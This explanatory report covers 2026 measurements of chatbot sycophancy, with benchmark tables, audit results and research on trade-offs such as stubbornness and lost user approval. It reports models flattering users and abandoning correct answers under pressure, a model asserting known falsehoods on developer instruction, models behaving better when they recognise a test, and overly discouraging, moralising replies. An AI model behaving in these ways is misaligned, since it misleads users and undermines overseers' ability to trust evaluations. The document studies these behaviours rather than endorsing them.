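Developers report sycophancy in 2026 by such different methods that their figures can't be used to rank their models. The figures for Grok 4.20 come from xAI's own two tests. Anthropic used MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. Wizwand, an outside source, has a leaderboard called *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, with results dated April 2026.

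| Model | What the test counts | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Factual answers changed by a wrong suggestion | 4% | 7% for Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | Answers that shift with the user's views | 35% | 36% for Grok 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | 3.1% | 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sycophancy on SYCON-Bench | 53% | 34% for GPT-4o |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Sycophancy on SYCON-Bench | 53% | 68% for Gemini 3 Flash |

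The leaderboard's result for GPT-5.2 is the most surprising, because OpenAI had reported large reductions in sycophancy since GPT-4o. A 19-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce in a test of this size, which the title gives as 100. But GPT-4o had several versions, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether it tested the one that flattered ChatGPT's users. The result is therefore mainly a reason for more independent testing. No sycophancy rate published by Google for its own models has been found, so these two figures are the only ones here for Gemini.

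Anthropic also ran an automated audit of Sonnet 5. One model played users and set up tasks in about 2,900 sessions based on some 1,450 scenarios, and another scored the results on several dozen qualities. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy, which Anthropic defined as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios it chose. The audit also tested mostly the model itself, not the Claude app.

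Not all later models continued the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeyed developers' instructions to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. MASK measures this behavior, among others, though it is different from flattering users. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best overall audit result of any model so far, but an overall result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reduced sycophancy.

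Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures for the newer Mythos 5.2. Readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount its scores. Live measurements are less open to this objection because their users are real.

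### When the cure makes a chatbot cold or stubborn

Sonnet 5 scored slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic thinks this may be linked to Sonnet 5's drop in sycophancy. Staff who tried the model early also found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations, and the audit found no gain in warmth.

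A chatbot can also become stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested this by adding questions that models at first got wrong and having the user supply the right answer. Models that resisted false claims also tended to resist true ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The comparison included models made less sycophantic through instructions or by adjusting their internal activity.

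*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar conflict. A model can change its answer because of mere pressure or because of real evidence, and methods that reduced one behaviour often reduced the other, even when training aimed to get both right. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, and attempts to separate them brought modest gains that varied between models.

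This stubbornness would count as progress on some sycophancy tests. Yao and colleagues point out that how often a model changes its answers depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences it and how firmly it held its answer to begin with. Training mostly alters the second. A model can therefore score better by becoming more certain of all its answers, including the wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot abandons 30% of its correct answers when a user objects, and accepts 80% of valid corrections. After training against sycophancy, it abandons 10% of correct answers but accepts 40% of valid corrections. If users are right in one objection out of five, its accuracy after objections rises from 72% to 80%, but if they are right in half, it falls from 75% to 65%. The training improves accuracy only when users are wrong in more than two thirds of their objections, so a developer needs to test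 the chatbot on both valid and mistaken objections and know roughly how often each occurs.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* suggests that chatbots be more selective during the conversation itself. A chatbot could be supportive by default, but point out the assumptions in a loaded question or invite second thoughts when someone repeatedly asks for validation. These are proposals without test results, and a chatbot that asked people to reconsider too often would also be discouraging.

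### The price of lower approval

Even a well-targeted remedy may lose a company some of its users' goodwill. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred a chatbot that took their side, and the head of ChatGPT told staff that its safer version wasn't connecting with users. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* notes that such preferences give developers a reason to strengthen the harmful behaviour.

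The cost is unknown, because there appear to be no published figures on how many users a company lost by making its chatbot less sycophantic. Ratings in an experiment are also a poor guide to revenue. Flattery brought OpenAI public ridicule and then lawsuits, and a business that pays for help with its accounts needs a chatbot that points out its errors.

Companies might lose less if they could remove the false agreement but keep the warmth. OpenAI says it made GPT-5 friendlier and found no increase in sycophancy. But *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* cites a 2026 study in which training models to sound warm and friendly also made them more sycophantic, so developers can't assume they can have warmth without sycophancy. If only one company removes the false agreement, it may also lose users to a more flattering rival, and it would drop in public rankings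 that count visitors' votes.
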